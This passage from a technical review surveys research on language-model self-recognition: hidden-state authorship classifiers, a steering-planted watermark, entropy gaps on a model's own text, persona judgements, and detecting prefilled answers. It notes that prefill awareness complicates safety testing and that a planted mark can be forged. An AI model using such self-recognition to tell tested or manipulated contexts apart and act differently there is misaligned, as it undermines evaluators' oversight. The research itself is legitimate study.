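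Style can also pass from one model to another. Ko and colleagues tested six models that others had trained on the outputs of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. A version of ATLAS limited to these three families attributed 63% to 94% of the texts, depending on the model, to the teacher's family. A text can therefore have a style strongly characteristic of a family whose models didn't write it.

### Reading authorship from hidden states

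The trace might be in the text but not in the model's internal activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) looked for it in the activations. They had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences and compared these summaries with the human-written ones.

Their classifier works in three steps. The model first reads a summary while the researchers record the activations $A_l(x_i)$ at one layer $l$, usually near the middle of the network, for each of the $n$ tokens. They then average these into a single list of numbers:

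$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_l(x_i)$$

Finally, a linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

As a baseline, the researchers used *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token. An average surprise of 0.33 nats, for example, gives a perplexity of 1.39. A model should assign lower perplexity to its own summaries than to human ones. They scored both methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random model summary as more model-like than a random human one, which is 50% for random guessing.

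| Model | Hidden states, request shown | Perplexity, request shown | Hidden states, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

When the model sees the request and the article, perplexity does almost as well as the hidden states. If it reads only the summary, perplexity fails, probably because names and events that the article made predictable become surprising regardless of who wrote the summary. The hidden states lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. When Ardoin and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so those differences don't explain the result either.

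As in the earlier tests against human text, though, the classifiers may have learned only what AI writing looks like in general. Ardoin and colleagues also ran their trained classifiers on summaries by the other models. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time with that model's own summaries and 98.7% with Ministral's, so it evidently labelled Ministral's text as model-written just as readily as Llama's. The classifier for Ministral dropped from 99.9% with its own model's summaries to between 77% and 81% with those of the Llama models, so part of what it had learned was particular to Ministral.

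It is also unclear how much the model contributes, since hidden states contain information about the input words. A classifier can pick up telltale words from them even if the network never computes anything about authorship. Even the weakest layer, usually the first, was within 2.4 percentage points of the best.

### A planted signature

In the second half of their work, Ardoin and colleagues added a signal of their own. While a model wrote, they changed its activations at every token:

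$$A_l(x_i) \leftarrow A_l(x_i) + \alpha v$$

Changing activations in a chosen direction like this is called *steering*. Here the direction $v$ is a random list of numbers, 99.7% of them zero, and $\alpha = 5$ sets its strength. The change slightly shifts which words the model outputs, with little measurable loss of quality in most tests.

To recover the signature, the researchers gave the finished text to the same model without steering. A small neural network used the activations for each token to predict which of two random directions the writer had been steered along, and the majority of these predictions determined the result for the whole text. This gave F1 scores of 99% to 100% for the two 8B models and 84% to 96% for the smaller ones. The signature largely survived rewording by another program, with accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 99.1% to 89.3%. Checking which direction the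 activations aligned with more closely, without a trained network, gave the right answer for 84.6% of texts.

The reported detection rates of over 98% come partly from these planted signatures, a kind of watermark. The researchers chose the mark, planted it and trained a detector to find it. Different marks make two otherwise identical copies of a model distinguishable, and anyone who learned the secret direction could put the same mark on other text. Natural self-recognition would have to work on the model's unmarked text, and the researchers never asked the model about authorship in these experiments.

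The experiment shows that a small change in a model's activations can leave a pattern in its text that reappears when the same model reads that text. Detectors trained on Llama models did much worse on text from a steered Ministral model, often scoring close to chance, so the pattern depends on the network that reads it.

### Putting the signal into the answer

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the information in models' hidden states to produce correct answers. They showed three 8B models (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3) answers to general questions, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. The models were right only 39% to 49% of the time on average.

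For each model, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, in the final layer, for its own texts and for texts from another source. In each of the two groups they found the 64 directions that capture most of the activations. Given a new text with activations $h$, they measured how much of $h$ lies along each set of directions:

$$E_s = \lVert V_s^{\top} h \rVert, \qquad E_o = \lVert V_o^{\top} h \rVert$$

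Here $V_s$ contains the directions for the model's own texts and $V_o$ those for the other source. If $E_s$ is larger, the rule classifies the text as the model's own. The method then pushes $h$ towards the matching answer, strongly enough that the model gives it.

Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for the DeepSeek model. But the decision comes from the added rule, and the push only makes the model output it. Once the push was strong enough, increasing it made almost no difference to Qwen's accuracy, as expected if that accuracy is the rule's. The result shows that someone with labelled examples can decode authorship from the final layer, but not that the model uses this information. Accuracy also varied with the other author. Qwen with the added rule was right for 99.5% of texts when the other author was human, but for only 66% when it was Llama.

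Zhou and colleagues think models fail because information gets lost in the last step, when the network turns its final activations into token probabilities. That step does discard most of what the activations contain, but it does so for every question, including those that models answer well, so this doesn't explain why information about authorship in particular gets lost.

### How post-training changes the answers

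*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) traced a similar failure through the network. The task was to tell whether a human or an AI had written a text, so a model could answer correctly without recognising any text as its own.

In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages that imitated students' messages. When the models later judged single messages, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%, with any of the five prompts Laubrock used.

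The models also rated their confidence. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.4's ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 53% to 73% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 69% to 90% of the time. (People in a separate experiment reached 82%.) Much of the models' apparent near-total failure was therefore reluctance to answer "AI". A judge that answers "AI" only when nearly certain will miss most AI messages, even if it ranks them well.

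Balanced accuracy doesn't solve this problem. In the individual tests by Barkhordar and Thapa, GPT-5 never labelled any code as its own, so its balanced accuracy would be 50% even if its confidence tracked authorship well. They note this limitation.

For the main study, Laubrock tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. To get around the reluctance, the study used the probabilities of the two answers to score how strongly a model leaned towards "AI" for each text. It reports the results as d′, which restates the AUROC on the scale Davidson and colleagues used for pairs of answers. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 50%, and a d′ of 1 to 76%.

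Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations ranked AI chat messages above human ones 83% of the time (median d′ = 1.35). A classifier that only counted words reached 89% (d′ = 1.73). The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance. On the chats, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.36 as a base model and −0.81 after post-training, when it ranked AI messages above human ones only 28% of the time. Reluctance to answer "AI" can't produce this, because it lowers the "AI" score of every text alike. The model must have treated signs of human writing as signs of AI.

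Comparing base and post-trained models on the same prompt, Laubrock found that d′ fell by 0.34 on average, or roughly 10 percentage points for a model near chance. It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, though the size and sometimes the direction of a change depended on the wording of the prompt. (Post-training doesn't damage every judgement. Several base models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, and post-training repaired this.)

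To locate the change, Laubrock ran the same prompt through two versions of a model and copied activations from one into the other. The base version of Apertus, a 32-layer model, had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries. This fell to −0.04 after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Copying the base version's activations for the text into the later version at layer 16 left d′ near chance, at −0.11. Copying only the activations for the words after the text, which contain the question, raised it to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions perform differently because of how they process the question after reading the text.

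The weights responsible for the change are in even earlier layers. Laubrock also built mixed models, with the lower layers from one version and the upper layers from the other. The first 8 layers of the base version of Apertus were enough to bring d′ back to 0.59, although all 24 layers above them came from the later version. This counts against the idea that information is lost only in the final step.

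In most cases, models answered better when they were shown 16 labelled examples before the text, which suggests that some of the failure came from a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like. But an idea that is correct for one kind of text may be wrong for another. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on about 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. Compared with a model trained on the conversations alone, it answered better on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on the chats it tended to give the wrong answer. Some features that mark AI writing in a news article seem to mark human writing in a chat.

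## Do models react to their own text without being asked?

Laubrock's experiments showed that a question about authorship can itself mislead a model. Asvin G. and Lindsey instead gave models text to read and measured their uncertainty about each next token, which does not require asking the models anything.

They measured entropy because low surprise would prove little. A model draws its text from its own probabilities, so that text must consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Entropy depends only on the text so far, and a model need not be more certain after its own words than after someone else's.

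In a first comparison, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. A model that gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3% has an entropy of 0.02 nats, while 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice between five or six equally likely tokens. But chat answers and web pages also differ in format and content, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

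### Five models read one another

The main experiment removes most of these differences. Post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed in its own turn as if it had just written them. The researchers averaged each model's entropy over the tokens.

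Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just plainer, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. If each model's lowest value had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, the chance of all five matching their own would have been 1 in 3,125.

With Llama as the reader, the researchers also put the answers in the user's turn, and then removed the chat formatting altogether. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers each time, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. (In the tests by St. Amand and colleagues, which asked models about authorship, accuracy was lower when the text was in the assistant's turn. This is an early hint that the two kinds of test measure different things.)

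The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers, so the post-trained model's answers don't produce lower entropy in every network with Llama's pretraining. This result doesn't show how a base model reacts to its own text, because the base version had not written any of the answers. A test of OLMo 3 32B provides better evidence on that question. Its base version had no lower entropy on its own text than on other models' answers.

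When all five models wrote and read as pirates, or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect doesn't depend on the default Assistant persona. The researchers then had Llama write under one of eight personas and read under the same or a different one. Its entropy was lower when the two matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant.

### Larger models show a larger gap

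Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with two or three post-trained models in each of four size classes. Models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) showed no gap in entropy. At about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text. Reading another model's answer was therefore like having 11% to 49% more equally likely options at a typical token ($e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$).

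The small models read their own answers alongside those of the five large models. A small model's answers may wander more, which would make them harder for any reader to predict and could hide a weak effect.

According to the paper's abstract, on-policy entropy is three to four times lower than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes". But the comparison between authors shows no gap at 2 billion parameters, so the claim can't apply there. A ratio that large probably also reflects the difference between the assistant's turn and other text.

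### How surprise affects the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey hypothesise that a model becomes more certain when the text matches its predictions. They found some support for this in base Llama. When it continued web pages at temperature 1, where tokens are drawn exactly according to its probabilities, its entropy stayed roughly level. Its entropy fell over the course of the text at lower temperatures and rose at a high temperature.

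They then tested the hypothesis one token at a time. They fixed a context and recorded the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction. Next they appended a single token with surprise $S$ and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. They did this with twenty tokens of different ranks, from the likeliest down. The context was the same each time, so any differences in $H'$ came from the appended token. The results roughly followed a straight line:

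$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy, so −0.4 means a drop of 40%. The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise relative to what the model expected, and it is 0 when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy when excess surprise is 0.

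Take the earlier example of a model that, after "Please rerun the", gives "suite" a probability of 0.9 and "tests" 0.1, so that $H$ is 0.33 nats. Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 and that $\beta$ is either 0 or −0.4. (These values are invented for illustration.)

| Appended token | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suite" | 0.11 | −0.68 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
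| "tests" | 2.30 | 6.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

If the model draws the token itself, it picks "suite" nine times out of ten, and the average new entropy is 0.33 nats with $\beta = 0$ and 0.20 with $\beta = -0.4$. The surprise term cancels out because a model's own samples are on average as surprising as it predicts, which leaves only the effect of $\beta$. If the token comes from a writer who chooses "tests" half the time, the averages are 0.50 and 0.37. In this example, $\beta$ lowers entropy by the same amount for both writers, and $a$ produces the gap of 0.18 nats between them.

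Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three conditions: post-trained Llama with chat formatting on the 20 questions, the same model without chat formatting on 50 passages of web text, and base Llama on web text. The slope $a$ was similar in all three. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative under chat formatting.

It is not settled why $\beta$ is negative only there. Post-training mostly adjusts the assistant's turns, so it could make a model more confident specifically in text with that formatting. The researchers suggest that this confidence could reinforce itself, because a confident model produces mostly unsurprising tokens, and reading them makes it more confident still.

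Part of the explanation may be where they measured. They describe the chat measurements as taken at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. A companion paper by the first author, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), describes the first token of an answer as high in entropy under any prompt. A model can open an answer in many ways, and once it has the first word, the next few are often easier to predict. (The tokens in the illustration of the method, "were", "lived" and "built", look more like words from mid-sentence, so some measurements may have come later.)

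A strongly negative $\beta$ can't persist through a whole answer, because if entropy fell by 40% at every token, less than 1% would remain after ten tokens. To isolate the effect of the formatting, one would have to measure in the middle of the same answers with and without the chat markers.

The equation may also explain why the own-text gap might appear only after post-training, even though $a$ is similar in the base model. A writer with different habits surprises a confident model more than a less confident one. For a model that gives "suite" 90%, the half-and-half writer's choices produce an average surprise 0.88 nats above the model's expected surprise. For a model that gives "suite" 60%, the excess is only 0.04 nats, which with $a = 0.2$ would raise its entropy by less than 0.01 nats. Post-training could therefore create the gap just by making a model more confident, without adding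 any mechanism for telling authors apart.

### Changing the surprise signal inside the network

The equation describes a correlation between the model's input and output. To look for the cause inside the network, Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded Llama's activations at layer 21 of 80 and sorted them into bins by how surprising the latest token was. The bins' average activations formed a curve ordered from low surprise to high.

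They then steered the model by adding half the difference between one bin's average and the overall average in layers 0 to 39. With the text unchanged, steering towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards high surprise raised it. So the model's internal record of surprise affects how certain it is.

The activations also contain a record of the entropy of the coming prediction. Steering this record across the bins' full range of 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat text and 0.06 in web text, although one might expect it to have the more direct effect. The record seems to reflect the entropy without controlling it. The comparison isn't exact, because the entropy test used a stronger push (1.5 times the difference instead of half) in fewer layers (4 to 20).

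The steering test shows that surprise can change entropy, but not how much of the own-text gap surprise causes. One could find out by suppressing the surprise signal while a model reads its own and others' answers. If the gap disappeared, surprise would account for it.

Another result suggests that the gap involves more than the amount of surprise. The researchers replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with answers by Qwen 2.5 3B, keeping the format the same. The directions in which the network represented surprise and entropy were then nearly at right angles to those it used for its own answers. For text by others, the post-trained model mostly used directions similar to the base model's.

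If authorship mattered only through how surprising the text is, we would expect the same set of directions to represent both authorship and surprise, with other writers' text further towards the high-surprise end. But the replacement text came from one much smaller model, so the directions may also depend on differences in style or quality.

### Choosing a topic before the first word

A model can also be more or less certain of what it will write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey call the spread over possible topics *semantic entropy*. They measured it with eight open requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting. A post-trained model and a base model each answered every request 50 times at temperature 1. For all eight requests, the post-trained model named fewer topics and gave its most common topic in a larger share of its answers.

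This alone doesn't prove that the model chooses before its first word. It could write "One food I find interesting is", choose a food only then, and still pick the same one nearly every time. The paper's test of whether models can report a prefill is better evidence of an early choice. When the researchers replaced what the model had stored while reading the request, the model changed its judgement about whether someone else had started its answer.

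If the model chooses a topic early, a prefill on another topic should disturb it. The researchers took openings such as "Haggis is" from the model's answers to specific requests. They placed each opening after the request it came from and after the matching open request, for which the model would probably have chosen another topic. The model then continued the answer ten times in each condition.

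In all eight cases, the post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer (tokens 6 to 300) when the opening followed the open request. The effect was reversed in the base model.

One sentence in the paper states the opposite for the post-trained model, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the abstract, the figure caption and the discussion all describe a rise. The sentence after the slip suggests that the base model's result is reversed because the prefill narrows an open choice, which only makes sense if the base model's entropy fell after the open request.

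The openings are identical in the two conditions, so their style can't explain the difference. But the requests differ, and "Describe haggis" is a more definite task than "Think of a food", so it might leave less room for variation over the next 300 tokens even in a model with no plan. The base model's result is only partial evidence against this, because base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

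A cleaner test would keep the open request and vary the prefill, naming either the food the model usually picks or one it rarely picks. If a broken plan causes the rise in entropy, entropy should be higher after the rarely picked food.

Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, which complicates the use of prefills in training and safety testing.

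### Recognition or familiarity?

Asvin G. and Lindsey regard the entropy gap as implicit recognition, mainly because it depends on the match between reader and writer and persists across changes of turn and persona. They interpret the gap, together with the early choice of topic, as a sign that post-training moves a model from simulating a character towards acting as one.

The simpler explanation is familiarity. Post-training teaches a model certain ways of answering, and the model predicts text more confidently when it follows them. A model's own answers follow them more consistently than another model's do, so each model would have the lowest entropy on its own text even if nothing in the network represented who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey themselves say that likelihood and familiarity probably contribute.

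Training with rewards narrows a model's choices in a way that has nothing to do with authorship. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, use the standard formula for a model that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If an option had the probability $q_j$ before training and brings the reward $R_j$, the ideal probability afterwards is

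$$p_j = \frac{q_j\, e^{R_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{R_k/\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two options start out equally likely and bring rewards of 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first ends up with a probability of 88%, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37 nats. Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5 9B to choose the next step in two small agent tasks, and the entropy of its choices did fall in the later rounds as its reward rose. They did not compare a model's own text with anyone else's, but their result shows that lower entropy is an ordinary product of reward training.

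A few typical words may be enough to bring on this narrow state. *LLM Probability Concentration (2025)* hypothesises that base models already contain low-entropy continuations, and that post-training steers them there with stylistic words such as "Sure". The researchers tested this by letting a 70B base model write and having Llama 3 8B Instruct supply a single word wherever the base model was unsure. The results suggest that such words narrow the base model's predictions. Since the words came from another model, a text doesn't have to be a model's own to lower that model's entropy. This would explain the cross-reading results only if each model also responds best to its own typical words, which is plausible.

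Llama 3.1 70B has very low entropy when it reads famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence. But G. found that when asked, it almost never identifies them as its own writing. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't make the model identify a text as its own, and a high score on an entropy-based test of "self-recognition" could just mean that the text is well known.

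The two explanations make different predictions about longer texts. G. had Llama answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read the answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original persona prompt. By token 80 the difference had shrunk considerably, as if the model had adapted to the character's voice. If models adapt to other models' text in the same way, familiarity predicts that the entropy gap will shrink as they read more of it. Recognition of an author should become more certain with more text, so a gap that lasted or widened would be evidence for recognition.

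An even more direct test would compare a model's own text with passages by other writers that are equally unsurprising to the model, and check whether its entropy is still lower on its own text. The cross-reading results are good evidence that models respond differently to their own text, but until someone runs this test, familiarity could explain most of the difference. The rise in entropy after an identical opening and the separate internal directions for own and foreign text are the hardest results to explain by familiar wording.

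### Later work and the untested cases

Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found some support in a wider range of models. In 13 of 25 models with downloadable weights, drawn from 14 developers, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from other text, and the next-token predictions followed this "self-index". The index could depend on the markers that show whose turn it is, which the cross-reading experiment held fixed. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of that experiment or of the fit between surprise and entropy.

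Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the frontier, and several experiments used only Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. Newer models rarely mention anything unusual when someone has replaced one of the assistant's turns in a conversation they are continuing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever commented on the change without being asked. The other models may still have reacted, because a model's entropy can change without any comment in its text.

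The prompts were also simple, and the researchers did not test agents carrying out tasks. An agent's context mixes its own notes with test results, files and messages from other programs, often switching every few lines. The agent's entropy might fall each time it returns to its own text, or the text from other sources might keep it high throughout.

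## What do models rely on when asked whether they wrote something?

A model's entropy can fall on its own text even when nobody asks who wrote it. To answer a question about authorship, the network must also turn what it has read into a "yes" or a "no". Researchers have studied this step by changing models' internal activations and checking whether the answers changed.

### A direction for "mine" in a small model

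Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested a small chat model and its base model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. Each model summarised articles or continued the opening of a text, then judged authorship with the original instructions in view. In pairwise tests, the chat model could tell its own text from human text on all four datasets, and at first it could usually tell its own text from other models' text too.

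Much of Llama's success against other models came from length, because it often wrote more than they did. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, Llama mostly lost the ability to tell its text from other models'. The base model was an exception, since its output can be degenerate. Llama could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less often than before. On the one dataset where people had written more than Llama, its accuracy improved after the cut, because it had been choosing the wrong text based on length.

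In individual tests, the researchers counted how often Llama gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's. It did so 57%, 61% and 66% of the time on three datasets, and 52% on the fourth, which is within the range expected by chance. The base model scored between 48% and 51%. In pairwise tests on two datasets, the base model relied on length but in the wrong direction, attributing the longer text to someone else although its own texts were longer.

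Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like, which would explain why it uses length correctly. But a base model also has little practice answering questions, so its failure is weaker evidence about what it knows of its own style.

Llama could have done better by choosing whichever text had the lower perplexity. On the text-continuation dataset, its own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs. But the correlation between relative perplexity and Llama's answers was −0.04 on that dataset and no higher than 0.16 in any comparison.

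To see what Llama used instead, the researchers looked for a direction in its activations that separated "mine" from "not mine". They started with 734 pairs of texts that Llama had judged correctly and with high confidence, each pair containing one text by Llama and one by a human. They asked Llama about these texts again, this time with "A" and "B" as the possible answers, and varied which letter meant "me". For the 290 pairs where Llama was right about both texts, they subtracted its average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own. Finally, they removed the parts of the difference that also separated "A" from "B", "yes" from "no", or "I" from "she", so that the direction wouldn't simply favour a particular answer word.

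Adding this direction to the activations at around layer 16 of 32 made Llama claim to have written every text it was shown, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any of them. In an open-ended test, the unsteered model attributed a news article about election lawsuits to a journalist. With steering, it said it had written the article. On an unrelated question about recognising a person's name, adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect, and subtracting it had a modest effect.

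Llama also uses the direction when nobody is steering the model. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed that component from the activations, the share of texts Llama labelled as its own dropped from about 50% to under 30%. Removing the component did not affect performance on unrelated tasks.

These tests might show how the model states a verdict rather than how it reaches one. A model that claims every text as its own no longer distinguishes its writing from other people's. The researchers therefore also added the direction only to the words of the text, not to the position where the model answers. In pairwise tests, this could make Llama switch its choice to the altered text. A general tendency to say "mine" can't explain the switch, because Llama answered only with the number of one of the two texts.

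Removing the direction from the words had a much smaller effect. It lowered the probability of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a change with no effect. Llama's answers about authorship must depend mostly on other features of the text.

The direction seems to track how much a text resembles a chat assistant's output. The texts with the highest activations were cheerful and conversational, and those with the lowest were unpleasant or technical. This would explain why Llama could distinguish its own text from human writing but not from other assistants' writing when the texts were the same length. The base model's activations along the direction were also higher for text it had written, but they were unrelated to its answers, so it did not use this signal when answering.

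### Personas that claim each other's text

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is better at this task than the 8B model. It gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 when shown one-sentence news summaries it had written as the default Assistant. To test what happens when the model plays someone else, G. gave it 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each persona summarised the same 30 news articles. Then the 22 personas and the Assistant each judged all the summaries.

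Personas were good at recognising their own summaries, giving "Me" an average probability of 0.78, and no other persona claimed a given persona's text more strongly than its author did. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries (0.89) and rejected the pirate's (0.05). More surprising were the judgements between unusual characters. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. (This follows the paper's definition, which puts the writer before the evaluator. Reading the pair in the other order would swap the two characters.)

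If the model only judged how similar two voices are, the two numbers should be about the same. G. suggests that the model instead compares two explanations of the text, namely that its current persona wrote it or that the Assistant did. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "Me" for a text $x$ is

$$P(\text{Me}) = \frac{q_e(x)}{q_e(x) + q_A(x)}$$

where $q_e(x)$ is the probability of the text under the evaluator's persona and $q_A(x)$ its probability under the Assistant. Only the ratio between the two matters, which is why statisticians call this a likelihood-ratio test.

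Suppose a single word decides each case. The dragon's summary contains "hoard", and the pirate's contains "crew", which is also common in ordinary news. With invented probabilities for these words, the test can reproduce both results:

| Evaluator and word | Probability under evaluator | Probability under Assistant | Ratio | P(Me) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate reads "hoard" | 0.060 | 0.002 | 30 | 97% |
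| Dragon reads "crew" | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 30% |

The pirate wouldn't often write "hoard", but the Assistant would almost never write it, so the pirate claims the word even though the dragon is more likely to have written it.

Comparing the pirate with the real writer, the dragon, would give a different result. If the dragon gives "hoard" a probability of 0.30, the pirate's ratio is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2, and P(Me) is 17%. More generally, no set of probabilities can assign text a higher log-probability, on average, than the set it was sampled from. An evaluator that compared itself with the real writer should therefore rarely assign a P(Me) of 0.97 to the writer's text.

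### Why the Assistant might be the standard of comparison

G. tested the idea by subtracting each evaluator's average entropy on a summary from the Assistant's. For distinctive evaluators such as the pirate and the dragon, this difference was a better predictor of which summaries they claimed than either the evaluator's entropy alone or a comparison with the writer's entropy.

He then replaced the Assistant as the standard of comparison with each of the other 22 personas in turn. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 standards. For evaluators that resemble the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd, and the base model didn't do well as a standard either.

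A possible reason is that a prompt such as "You are a pirate" shifts the model's activations away from those of the Assistant. The model could then recover the Assistant's predictions by undoing the shift, but the prompt contains no information about how to predict like a dragon. G. calls this explanation speculative and did not trace the computation inside the network.

The idea also doesn't easily explain the Assistant's own judgements. The Assistant was less likely to claim a summary the more its entropy exceeded that of the persona who wrote it (r = −0.81 across the 22 personas). But under the proposed explanation, the Assistant should have no more access to the writer's predictions than the pirate does. Both the entropy gap and the claim rate may reflect how unusual the writer's voice is. The distance between the persona's activations and the Assistant's, measured without showing any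 summary, predicted the Assistant's claims at least as well (r = −0.88).

Entropy is also only a rough substitute for the likelihood ratio. If the model gives "hoard" a probability of 0.9 as the pirate and gives "savings" the same probability as the Assistant, the two entropies can be equal even though the predictions are very different. A more direct test would calculate the log-probability of the actual words under both prompts and check whether the difference between the two values predicts the model's answers.

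The evidence comes from one author's largely correlational study of one model. When G. used the entropy measures to predict the judgements of an evaluator he had left out of the fit, the correlation between the predictions and the evaluator's actual answers averaged 0.47, so the measures leave most of the variation unexplained.

### Claiming a base model's text and disowning Shakespeare

The Assistant was about as confident in claiming the base model's summaries as in claiming its own. The answer "Me" therefore seems closer to "I could have written this", and doesn't show that the post-trained model produced the text. A one-sentence news summary may leave little room for the two versions to differ. The model's own text can also fail by that standard, since its confidence that it had written the text collapsed when G. had it write at a temperature of 2.5 or above, which makes its word choices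 much more random.

The likelihood ratio alone doesn't explain why the model classifies famous passages as not its own, even though its entropy on them is very low. If the model has memorised a speech and can reproduce it under any persona, the speech is about equally probable under each of them. The ratio is then close to 1, which should leave P(Me) near 50%.

The model may be recognising the real author instead. G. found that the model can identify famous human authors from a few snippets, and that this ability seems to share some of the circuitry it uses to recognise its own text. If it knows that a line is by Shakespeare, it can rule itself out as the author without considering its own style.

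Another experiment shows that entropy still has some effect on the answers. G. steered the model along a direction that tracks how uncertain its next prediction will be. Without steering, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Strong steering towards low entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

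Most of this effect came from the words before the summary. Steering only those words towards low entropy raised P(Me) for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text, and strong steering in either direction made it reject its own. The steering therefore seems to change how likely the model is to claim whatever text comes next, without helping it tell its own summaries from human ones.

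### Comparing an answer with the stored request

Models can also be asked whether the opening of an answer was prefilled, meaning that someone else wrote it. In this case, the model can see the request and the answer in the same conversation. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that its answers would be prefilled half the time. They asked it to answer a request, analyse its answer and then say whether the opening was prefilled.

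A language model saves a set of numbers, called *keys and values*, for every token at each layer and looks them up when it processes later tokens. The experiment relies on this because researchers can replace the saved numbers for the user's request while leaving the answer as it is.

Suppose the model is asked to think of a food, answers "pizza" and correctly classifies that answer as not prefilled. When the researchers then swap in the keys and values from "Describe haggis", the model classifies the answer as prefilled. For each of the eight topics they tried, the swap caused this error at one or more of the points where they made it.

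The swap also worked in the other direction. For five topics, when a prefill such as "Haggis is" followed the open request, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing the stored request with one such as "Describe haggis" lowered this probability to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

The swap still changed the verdict when the researchers delayed it until the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then, the model had already processed the answer, and any effect of surprise on its entropy had already happened. The model must therefore use the stored request when it analyses its answer.

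They also split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions they had found for entropy and surprise, and a remainder. Adding only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. This is good evidence for a route separate from the entropy effect, although surprise could also be represented in directions they hadn't identified.

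The result doesn't extend to every question about authorship. In the persona study, steering along an entropy direction strongly changed the answers about summaries. A model may use one method to judge a text someone shows it and another to judge the opening of its own reply.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as an intention that the model compares with what it wrote. But the swap replaces the request as well as any intention formed while reading it. After the swap, the stored request is for haggis and the answer is about pizza. The model could detect this mismatch without ever having planned to write about either.

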